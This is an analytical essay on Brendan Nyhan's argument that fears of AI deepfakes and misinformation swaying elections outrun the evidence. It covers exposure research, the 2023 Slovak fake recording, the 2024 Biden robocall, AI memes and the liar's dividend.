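# Brendan Nyhan on generative AI, deepfakes and election misinformation

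## Nyhan's research and the evidence on how far false content reaches voters

Brendan Nyhan (born 1978) is an American political scientist and a professor of government at Dartmouth College. His research covers misinformation, political scandals and how people respond when someone challenges a false belief they hold. From 2001 to 2004 he co-edited Spinsanity, a website that critiqued political spin. After the 2016 US election, he and several co-authors measured how much false political content Americans come across online. Since 2023 he has argued in public that fears that artificial intelligence will transform elections go beyond the evidence.

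Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is false content spread with intent to deceive. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to realistically imitate a real person. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. Exposure is how often people see a piece of content, not how often they like, share or comment on it. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or whom they support, and mobilization means getting people who are already on side to vote, donate or act.

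Nyhan responds to the fear that generative AI, by making realistic fakes cheap to produce, will lead propagandists to make many more of them and flood social media. Voters would then see the fakes, believe them and vote differently. (A related worry, the liar's dividend, is that public figures can benefit by dismissing real evidence as fake.) Many people hold some version of this fear. Lewandowsky (2024), in *Truth and democracy in an era of misinformation*, cites a World Economic Forum survey in which nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, surveyed 1,000 US adults about the 2024 presidential election, and four in five expressed some worry about AI's role. Worry correlated with watching the news, especially on television,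 but not with having used tools like ChatGPT.

Nyhan's own research is mainly about whether voters see false content at all. Separate research on whether political messages change the votes of people who see them has mostly found small effects.

### The 2024 Nature paper

Nyhan's evidence is set out most fully in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak et al., 2024), a review he wrote with Ceren Budak, David Rothschild, Emily Thorson and Duncan Watts. They identify three beliefs in public debate that they think are wrong: that ordinary users come across a lot of false and inflammatory material, that platforms' algorithms are mostly to blame for showing it to them, and that social media is a main cause of wider problems such as polarization. They submitted the paper to *Nature* in October 2021, and most of their exposure figures date from 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT.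 The paper is about how false content travels and contains very little about AI.

Budak and colleagues' best evidence on algorithms is an experiment in which researchers switched a large random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months. The usual ranked feed showed people more content from politically like-minded sources but less from untrustworthy ones, and the switch had no measurable effect on a range of political attitudes. Budak and colleagues give more weight to demand, because people who consume a lot of untrustworthy content tend to look for it. Later work on web search is consistent with this. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* reports that the probability of engaging with an unreliable site was 0.926 when people were searching for such a site and 0.003 when they were not.

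They note that when researchers got Americans to use Facebook less, hostility between the parties did not measurably change, though views on issues became less polarized. They object that commentators treat correlations as evidence of causation, but they do not conclude that social media is harmless.

For the argument about AI, exposure matters most, and here Budak and colleagues list four habits that inflate it:

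- **Totals without the size of the platform.** Facebook reported that content from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake American accounts, reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. The press repeated that number widely. Far fewer people noticed the estimate that such content made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the Facebook news feed.
- **Personal exposure without the rest of the person's news.** Articles from 490 untrustworthy websites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites, on average, just before and after the 2016 election. The underlying study is Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election*. With television in the denominator as well, another estimate puts fake news sites at 0.1% of the American media diet.
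- **Averages that a few heavy users pull upward.** The fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62% of the visits to those 490 sites.
- **Engagement in place of exposure.** Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites. In representative data the share was 2.5%.

In *Exposure to 'fake news' during the 2016 US election has been overstated*, a 2020 Dartmouth press release, Nyhan called online misinformation "a serious problem" and said that dealing with it properly requires knowing how big it is.

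### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

One of the studies behind the review, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), follows the chain from exposure to votes. The researchers worked with 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter accounts with a polling firm. They collected about 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed, covering the eight months before the election, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as part of foreign influence campaigns.

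One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about four Russian posts a day in the timeline, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the audience was poorly suited to persuading people to vote for Donald Trump, though well suited to mobilizing supporters. The polling firm interviewed the same respondents in April, in October and after the vote, which let Eady and colleagues also check whether people changed their minds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and issue positions, polarization or vote choice. They estimated the shift in votes toward Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from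 −1.15 to 0.78.

That is decent evidence against the bigger claims about 2016, but it has weaknesses. The concentration figure rests on one per cent of 1,496 people, or about 15 people with very busy timelines. "Exposure" means that a post was available in someone's timeline, and nobody knows whether the person saw it. Facebook's figure of 126 million has the same weakness because, as Eady and colleagues point out, it counts users who could have seen the content over two years. The data are observational and cover only Twitter, so they provide no evidence about the hacking and leaking of documents. Most exposure also came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed, which doesn't quite fit the idea of a fringe that seeks such material out. Eady and colleagues add that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

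### The denominator argument, worked through

Budak and colleagues supply enough numbers to do the arithmetic by hand. The 20 most widely viewed Facebook posts in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 drew 776.3 million views, and that was 0.04% of all US content views on the platform in the quarter. The total is therefore:

776.3 million ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1.94 trillion views

Now take a fake with 17 million views, the count that *The New York Times* reported in 2020 for a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden:

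17 million ÷ 1.94 trillion ≈ 0.0009%

That is about one view in 114,000, but the figure is only illustrative, because the Biden video collected its views in a different year and on several platforms, mostly outside Facebook. The 0.04% is also rounded, so the real total could be anywhere between about 1.7 and 2.2 trillion.

Budak and colleagues apply the same reasoning to deepfakes. They mention a study that found 31 deepfake videos on YouTube with more than 500,000 views each, and remark that such statistics "sound large until one considers the scale" of the platforms. The reasoning extends to generative AI, though they do not spell this out. If most people see little false content for reasons other than a shortage of fakes, making fakes cheaper will not by itself put many more of them in people's feeds.

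The argument is good against the word "flood" but weaker against a single damaging clip. The 1.94 trillion views cover everything on American Facebook, including baby photos and recipes. If only one view in twenty were political (a made-up figure), the fake's share of political views would be twenty times higher than its share of all views, but still only about 0.02%. However, if each of the fake's 17 million views came from a different American adult, it would have reached about 7% of the adult population. That second figure would matter more to a campaign worried about a forged recording in the last week before a close election.

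### What the paper concedes

Although average exposure is low, Budak and colleagues expect real-world harm at the far end of the distribution, among people who consume a great deal of false and extremist content. They want platforms to measure exposure in this group and be accountable for it. They also cite worrying evidence that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest.

A second gap is that nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to consume more false content. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time went to countries outside the US.

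The data are also limited. Most of these studies judge whole websites rather than individual articles or posts. This overcounts false content because untrustworthy sites also publish true stories, and undercounts it because respectable sites sometimes publish false ones. Researchers also rarely see what platforms show people, especially in phone apps. Guess, Lockett and colleagues (2020), including Nyhan, had already acknowledged that their measures missed social media platforms, mobile devices and headlines that people see in a feed without clicking. This is probably the most serious limit for deepfakes, because a study of website visits would miss a video that plays in a feed without a click.

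### The objections

The same issue of *Nature* carried an opposing comment, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, in which Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) argue that scholars who call the threat overblown are reading the evidence selectively. Their best example is the belief that fraud decided the 2020 US election. In a July 2023 survey, almost 40% of the US public and almost 70% of Republicans denied that the result was legitimate, and poll workers and their families have faced hate campaigns. Ecker and colleagues also compare the advice to wait for better evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries.

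The example shows that a large part of an electorate can come to believe a falsehood while fake news websites stay marginal, but it does not contradict the exposure figures. The fraud claim, the most consequential election falsehood of the period, came from a losing president and his allies and did not depend on a deepfake. Budak and colleagues name political elites and the mainstream press as key channels for false claims. Nyhan had made a similar point in a January 2018 interview, saying that people got vastly more misinformation from Donald Trump than from fake news websites.

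Much of the disagreement is over what counts as misinformation. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, object that Budak and colleagues define it narrowly, as false claims from unreliable clickbait sources, and that including hyperpartisan content from mainstream outlets would yield much larger effects. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, in *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, argue in more detail that lists of unreliable websites miss true facts selected or slanted to mislead. Such lists also miss how a false story can pass from a fringe site into mainstream coverage and reach people who never saw the original. The extremism researcher Berger (2024) complained that the *Nature* paper refutes only "three very specific claims".

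This objection is sound, because a count of visits to 490 websites gives only a minimum for how much misleading material people meet, and 5.9% is not the share of news that is false. But a broader definition gives limited support to concerns about AI fakes, since most of what it adds is partisan slant and half-truth from people with large audiences, who did not need AI to produce it. Defending the paper in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), Rothschild claimed only that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

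The debate about causes has continued in *American Psychologist*. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, argue that misinformation is more than negligibly prevalent under reasonably inclusive definitions, and that it does change important beliefs and behaviours. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, reply that polarization and mistrust explain both why people consume false content and why they act as they do. Neither of them co-wrote the *Nature* paper, and they go further than it does. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, answer that the influence runs in both directions.

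There is little direct evidence on effects. Dahlke and Hancock (2025), in *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, followed 1,194 American adults around the 2020 election and found that those who visited untrustworthy websites were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won. People inclined to doubt the result may also have sought out such sites, so the visits may not explain the whole difference. Guess and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning exposure at random in an experiment. They found that reading a single false article raised people's self-reported likelihood of voting, though probably not for long. Such an effect would be mobilization, which the argument about persuasion does not cover.

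### Exposure after 2016

The share of Americans who visited at least one untrustworthy website during the study period fell from 44.3% in 2016, when Nyhan first measured it, to 26.2% in 2020. The 2020 figure comes from Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), who repeated the analysis in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*. They found a lower share even though they used a list of 1,796 sites instead of the original 490 and added mobile browsing. Among people with the most conservative news diets, they found no significant change. According to Stanford University's *The 2020 election saw fewer people clicking on misinformation websites*, the researchers extrapolated that nearly 68 million Americans made 1.5 billion visits to these sites.

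The 2024 election is the better test because by then anyone could fill a website with machine-written text. The preprint *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which combines surveys with 6 million website visits by 1,069 adults, reports that the share of Americans visiting untrustworthy sites continued to decline. In April 2025, Verasight asked 1,000 Americans about this trend for *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites*, and 56% thought the share had risen since 2020, while 8% thought it had fallen. The preprint's finding is about the best evidence there is for Nyhan's position, although most people would not encounter a deepfake on a website.

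European data from inside the platforms look much less reassuring. Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organization, led a project that rated posts for misinformation and disinformation. In its second round, from October 2025, about 25% of TikTok posts, weighted by views, contained one or the other, up from about 20% in the first round. The share was about 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube and 11% on X.

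Those numbers are far above anything in the *Nature* paper, and much of the gap comes from the denominator. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers only posts "on public-interest topics", which according to PPC Land include health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics, so dance videos and football clips are not in the total. If one in twenty of a TikTok user's views were on such topics (again a made-up figure), a 25% rate would come to a little over 1% of everything that person watched. Still, one misleading post in four is a significant problem for someone who gets political news from TikTok, and rating individual posts catches misleading content that a list of websites would miss. The averages don't show whether a small minority does most of the viewing, as in the American studies. Finding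 out would require records of what individual users see, and no platform cooperated with Science Feedback on non-public data.

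## 2023: the claim that no deepfake had made a difference in politics

In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, several well-known people in technology and politics warned that AI would damage the 2024 US elections. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, told the Aspen Ideas Festival in June that the campaign would be "full, full of false information that anyone can generate", according to Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023). He also told CNBC the elections would be "a mess". Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI* quotes him blaming social media companies, which were shrinking the teams that deal with false information.

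Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May that he was "nervous" about AI and elections (The Independent, *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman 'nervous' about AI election manipulation*). In an August post covered by Futurism, he worried about "personalized 1:1 persuasion" combined with realistic generated media. When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the witnesses what threatened the 2024 election most immediately (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that someone could give an AI system everything a person had published, ask it for disinformation tailored to that person, and repeat this "for a million people before lunch". Senator Amy Klobuchar worried about fake videos of candidates and doubted that a small label at the end would help. In August, McKenzie (2023)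 reported in *Is That Real?* that academics at the University of Virginia feared a deepfake released too late to be corrected before the vote.

In "AI will change American elections, but not in the obvious way" (*The Economist*, 31 August 2023), Nyhan claimed that there was no convincing case of a deepfake making a difference in politics, that persuasion is very difficult, and that people are learning to distrust recordings and film, as they did with text online. The evidence on persuasion is by far the strongest, while some of the evidence on distrust goes against his claim.

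### What a convincing case would need

To show that a deepfake made a difference in an election, someone would need to know how many voters came across it, how many believed it, and what those people would have done without it. A surprising result after a deepfake is not enough. What voters would have done is the hardest to establish, because nobody can randomly assign a forged recording to half of a real electorate. The next best method would be to interview the same voters before and after the fake spread, and to have records of what each of them saw.

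Even good surveys would miss a small effect. Suppose that a fake moves half a percentage point of the vote in an evenly split race, and that pollsters interview separate samples before and after. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, each poll would need about:

0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.005)² ≈ 157,000 people

(The 0.5 is twice the variance of a yes-or-no answer in an even race, and 2.8 is the number of standard errors needed for that much certainty.) An ordinary poll interviews about 1,000 people. Interviewing the same people twice helps, but Eady and colleagues did that in their study of Russian accounts and still had an interval almost two points wide. Half a point is enough to decide some races. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

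So the lack of a convincing case is decent evidence that no deepfake had moved a well-polled election by ten points, but weak evidence that none had moved one by half a point. The track record was also short, because convincing fakes had only recently become easy to make. The Journalist's Resource does mention a manipulated audio clip from Nigeria's February 2023 election that falsely implicated a presidential candidate in ballot-rigging.

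In a podcast interview from about September 2023 (*Brendan Nyhan, part 2*, from the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure), Nyhan complained that platforms share so little data that researchers know little about what users see, and less about how it affects them. He was talking about social media in general and didn't mention AI, but the same lack of data makes it hard to prove whether a deepfake mattered.

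### The Slovak recording

Four weeks after the *Economist* article, a much harder case came up in Slovakia. On 28 September 2023, two days before the parliamentary election, Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted a recording on Telegram. According to the International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe*, it was supposedly of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, telling the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes in Roma villages. Both quickly said it was fake. The recording spread during Slovakia's pre-election "silence period", when the media may not discuss the election. Šimečka then lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine, and *The Times* of London asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes.

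Much of the speculation comes from the exit polls, which had Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that Fico's more distrustful supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his vote. The timing also counts against the speculation, because exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, and the recording had already been out for two days. If it had changed votes, the exit polls should have picked that up, unless the people it won over were unusually reluctant to admit it. The gap between the exit polls and the count mainly shows that the exit polls were wrong.

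Fico's party finished about five points ahead of Progressive Slovakia, or roughly 150,000 votes. To account for that gap by switching votes between the two parties, the recording would have had to convert about 75,000 people. Whether that is plausible depends on the size of the audience, and the available figures differ widely. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, puts it at tens of thousands, in which case nearly every listener would have had to switch. The Fulcrum's *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger* refers to "millions" who heard this recording and another fake. If two million people heard the recording, converting under 4% of them would have been enough, though that audience would be more than a third of the country's roughly 5.4 million people.

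The recording might also have worked by mobilizing voters. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, argues that it played a key role in bringing out disenchanted voters, but also calls the analysis speculative because data are lacking. Closing the gap this way would have taken about twice as many people as getting voters to switch sides, since a new voter closes it by one vote and a switcher by two.

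De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on conditions that existed long before the recording. Many Slovaks feel a historical affinity with Russia, and support for Ukraine was weakening. Only 18% trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. These conditions made a recording about vote-buying easier to believe, but it also repeated what many listeners already thought.

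They don't dismiss the recording either. They are sceptical of the argument that deepfakes matter little because few people consume misinformation, since that argument rests mostly on studies of a limited range of countries. Slovakia has very low trust in news, its pro-Russian propaganda circulates on Telegram, where researchers have trouble measuring reach, and prominent politicians shared the fake themselves. Nyhan's research on exposure is of little help here because most of it covers American web browsing and social media. Slovakia is not the convincing case he said was missing, but if the recording did shift the vote by a point or two, the existing evidence could not show it.

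### How hard it is to persuade voters

The claim about persuasion rests on randomized experiments, and Nyhan described two sets of them in the podcast interview. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). In a typical experiment, a campaign knocks on the doors of some randomly chosen voters and not others, and researchers then compare whom the two groups support. The average effect in general elections was zero. Kalla and Broockman did find effects when campaigns reached people long before election day, though these faded. They also found effects when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters.

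Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) did something similar for advertising, testing 49 ads in 59 survey experiments on 34,000 people. Seeing an ad moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale, and the effect on vote choice was too small to tell apart from zero. (Nyhan said in the interview that he believed the ads came from the 2020 campaign. They came from 2016.)

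These experiments measure what one more message adds when voters have already heard plenty from both sides. A forged recording of a candidate confessing to a crime is a different kind of message because it looks like news. The best evidence on such fakes comes from an experiment by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, described in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In the fall of 2020 they showed people a Facebook-like feed, which for some included a fake scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. The deepfake video made people think worse of Warren, but not significantly worse than an ordinary attack ad did. Warren had been out of the presidential race for months, so the result is a weak guide to the effect of a fake about a nominee in the last week of a campaign.

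Nyhan also allowed for an exception, calling the evidence from the rollout of Fox News "provocative" and saying it suggests that the channel can shift votes at the margin. Broockman and Kalla later paid regular Fox viewers to turn it off for a month, and Nyhan described the effects in that experiment as much more modest. "Very difficult" seems right for the average message, but a small average effect could still move a few votes in a close race.

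None of these experiments involved the tailored persuasion that Altman and Russell feared. The closest answer to that fear in 2023 came from other sceptics, Simon, Altay and Mercier. Their paper *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) makes the argument most like Nyhan's, in more detail than he did. It addresses the fears that generative AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and personalize it.

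They point out that AI makes a personalized message cheaper to write but not cheaper to deliver to the right person. Existing research on targeted political ads finds small effects that depend heavily on context, and the chatbots of 2023 had little information about the people they were writing for. In a footnote they mention chatbots that might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, which is close to what Altman was worried about, but they call this "entirely speculative" and do not discuss it further.

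On quantity, they reply, as Budak and colleagues do, that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. They add that more AI-written articles don't give people more time to read. On quality, they note that Photoshop has made convincing fake images possible for decades, and that fact-checkers struggle more with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context.

They also argue that AI can make reliable news more appealing, and that misinformation would have to gain 20 to 100 times as much appeal as reliable news does to outweigh that gain. Those multiples roughly follow if misleading content makes up between 1% and 5% of what people read. The calculation works for the information diet as a whole, but it is much less useful for judging one forged clip about one candidate, because better reporting on the budget or the weather does nothing to cancel out the clip. Simon and his co-authors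 accept that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies and that the harm could be larger elsewhere.

### Whether people are learning to distrust recordings

Altman partly agreed with Nyhan, saying he was nervous about elections until people got used to AI. Relevant evidence comes from an experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger, who used a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people and presented the invented Warren scandal as video, audio or text. The video and the text each deceived 42% of the people who received them and the audio deceived 44%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

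This supports Nyhan's broader position, because video had no special power to fool people. But it fits poorly with his comparison to text, because if people had learned to distrust what they read online, a made-up written story should not have deceived four in ten of them.

The researchers then asked the same people to pick out the deepfakes from a feed of eight news videos. Even the most politically knowledgeable group got only about five right. Sensational fakes were easier to spot, with 89% identifying a clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation but only 21% identifying one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about a tax plan. Lucas takes some comfort from this because the fakes that would do the most damage are also the least believable, but the vote-buying story in Slovakia was believable.

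People also rejected real footage when it suited them. Only 20% of Democrats thought a genuine clip of Barack Obama, caught hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, was authentic, compared with 50% of Republicans. For a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 58% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. This distrust follows party loyalty more than skill at spotting fakes, and it makes the liar's dividend possible.

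Deepfakes have improved since 2020, when truly convincing ones were still fairly hard to make, according to Nieman Lab. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers and found that people's average accuracy was about 56%, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of them also could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the fake themselves.

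People may still be growing more suspicious in general, and Nyhan's claim requires only that. These studies don't test this, which would require showing comparable samples the same clips several years apart. Suspicion also does harm when people can't tell real from fake. By September 2026, the experts in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) were worried that voters would start to doubt real material as well as fall for fakes.

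### The comparison with earlier panics

Sceptics often add that people have panicked about new media before. An October opinion piece in Undark (2023) listed many examples, including the destruction of print shops in 15th-century Europe, American parents' fears about radio in the 1930s, and Socrates' suspicion of writing. In Marketplace's *Should we worry about deepfakes and an epistemic apocalypse?* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote compared talk of fake news and "post-truth" to a moral panic and complained that people blame technology for a decline in trust that has older, political causes. Simon, Altay and Mercier class fears about generative AI with earlier panics about new media.

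The general theory comes from the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), who described a repeating cycle. A new technology alarms the public, politicians turn to scientists for answers, and the scientists start from scratch and work too slowly to settle anything before the next technology arrives. Orben is largely criticizing how research gets done, and her theory does not imply that each technology was harmless.

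Nyhan makes a narrower historical point. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* quotes him as writing that there was never a "golden age" of fact-based political debate, and that there is no systematic evidence that misperceptions are more common now than in the past. The 2024 *Nature* paper he co-wrote draws only one historical parallel, to the alarm over Russian posts after 2016.

The obvious objection is that a run of false alarms doesn't make the next alarm false. Blumenthal made a version of it at the July 2023 hearing, when he repeated an example from Russell's written testimony. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. A single bad prediction proves little, whether it comes from a sceptic or an alarmist, but a list of panics is biased because it leaves out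 the warnings that turned out to be right. The scare before the 2020 election is also weak evidence about later elections. Deepfakes did not play the part that people had feared, but one likely reason was that good ones were hard to make, and by 2023 they were getting easier to make.

The comparison with Russian posts is better than the ones with Gutenberg or radio, because researchers later measured who saw the posts and whether those people changed their minds. They found that the audience was mostly committed partisans, and they saw little sign of persuasion. Both findings could apply to deepfakes too. But who sees a deepfake depends on how it spreads, and in Slovakia politicians shared the fake themselves two days before the vote.

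## 2024: his remarks during the US campaign and how the claims fared

### The Biden robocall

The best-known election deepfake of 2024 was a recorded phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Thousands of people in New Hampshire received it on Sunday 21 January, two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary. The voice dismissed Republican efforts to draw Democrats into their primary as "a bunch of malarkey" and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election". Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

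Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, describes what he did. A New Orleans street magician made the recording for $150 with voice-cloning software. Kramer then sent a calling firm a list of people who had voted in the 2020 Democratic primary, and the firm placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was running a campaign to get Democrats to write in Biden's name. Biden was not on the ballot because of a dispute between the state and the national party. Sullivan was out to dinner when she noticed ten missed calls. She told Keith, in *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden*, that she rang one back and reached a woman who said she had received a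 call from Joe Biden.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It started from $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls that its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025. According to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), his lawyers had argued that the primary was only a straw poll and that the message never gave Biden's name. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. He then lost a civil case because he did not appear, and a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and barred him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal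 (2025) reported that he would pay neither the voters nor the fine.

Nobody has shown that the call kept anyone at home. The three voters who sued all realized that it was fake and voted anyway, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). The FCC did not have to look for an effect, because the law on false caller ID requires only an intent to defraud or harm. Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out in an interview carried by Fortune (2024) that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Biden could still have lost some votes to the call, but not enough to change the result, because he finished more than 50,000 votes ahead of his nearest rival, over five times the number of calls.

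New Hampshire records who votes, so a researcher with Kramer's list could compare turnout among the people he called with turnout among similar Democrats he did not call. With 9,581 people in each group and turnout near one half, the comparison could reliably detect only a drop of about two percentage points (roughly 190 voters) or more.

Nyhan does not seem to have commented publicly on the robocall, and his argument does not fit it well. His exposure research found that false content mostly reaches people who look for it, but a robocall goes to everyone on a list. The call also did not try to change anyone's preference between candidates, which most of the persuasion experiments measure. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, make a sceptical argument that suits the case better. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*,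 they point out that Kramer could have hired a voice impersonator. They also doubt that many people would believe the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote.

### Nyhan on AI-made memes

Nyhan commented on a more common use of AI, the political meme, in NPR's *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* on 30 August 2024. Shortly before, Donald Trump had posted an AI-made picture of Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam and falsely claimed her endorsement. He had also shared a fake image of his opponent, Kamala Harris, addressing a Soviet-style rally. His supporters were making pictures of him riding a lion, which nobody was likely to mistake for real events.

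Nyhan told NPR that AI is good at taking claims people make in text and "turning them into metaphorical representations". He saw the resulting pictures as a new version of the usual political memes and satire. He called them "chum for the folks who read a lot of political news online", who tend to consume slanted information. He thought the pictures remind people which side they are on and are unlikely to win over anyone who isn't already aligned with Trump.

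In September, for example, Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes how AI-made pictures of the supposed abuse then flooded the internet. The politicians had made the false claim in words, and their supporters used AI to illustrate it.

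Nyhan was giving an expert's judgment, not reporting a study of who saw these images. He expected the people who saw the most misleading or inflammatory content to be "from the fringes already". This is plausible for a meme that stays on a supporter's account, but less so once a presidential candidate reposts it and national news organizations report on it. Nyhan's *Nature* paper had named both as key channels for false claims. The fake Swift endorsement spread beyond the fringe to Swift herself, who gave it as one reason for publicly endorsing Harris on 10 September.

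He also conceded that such content might inflame or even mobilize people who already hold the most extreme views, and he worried about depictions of violence even when they are obviously fake. A change in turnout can decide an election even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that two candidates each have 100,000 supporters in a district and that 60% of each group votes. If memes raise turnout among one candidate's supporters to 61%, that candidate wins by 1,000 votes.

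There is some evidence that online messages can affect whether people vote. An eight-month field experiment with political ads on social media, aimed at 2 million persuadable voters, found small differences in turnout. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite it as evidence that political advertising is weak, but the effect was distinguishable from zero. Memes may have a smaller effect, because people who read a lot of political news probably vote at high rates already. Low average exposure offers little reassurance about violence, because it takes very few people to commit it.

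Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center told NPR that the most harmful fakes would be those that stop people from voting, perhaps with false reports of threats or outages at polling places, rather than those that make a candidate look bad. The New Hampshire call was an attempt to stop people from voting. Nyhan did not address this kind of fake in his remarks on memes.

### Doubt about real images

Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different objection in the same article. He suggested that people who constantly see realistic fakes may "start to just doubt everything". This could happen even if the fakes persuaded no one and had nothing to do with politics. Trump had already tried to exploit such doubt by claiming that the Harris campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at a rally, when both the crowd and the photograph were real.

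Other politicians used the same excuse. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported that he had made offensive comments on a pornography forum. Tuquero quotes an expert who called his explanation "nearly impossible". Robinson lost by almost 15 points, though he might have lost by more without the excuse.

Experiments give a better idea of whether the excuse works. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarize five studies they ran between 2020 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people real scandals, such as a politician's offensive remarks about race or gender, on video or as a transcript. Some participants then read a statement in which the politician called the story misleading or a deepfake and added that nobody can know what is true these days.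 Others got an apology, a plain denial or no response.

When the scandal was reported in text, falsely calling the story misinformation helped the politician. In one of the studies, 44% of people who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the claim of misinformation. The claim also swayed supporters of the other party. When the scandal was shown on video, Schiff and colleagues found no benefit in most cases. They also found that false claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media, and they found some evidence that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain.

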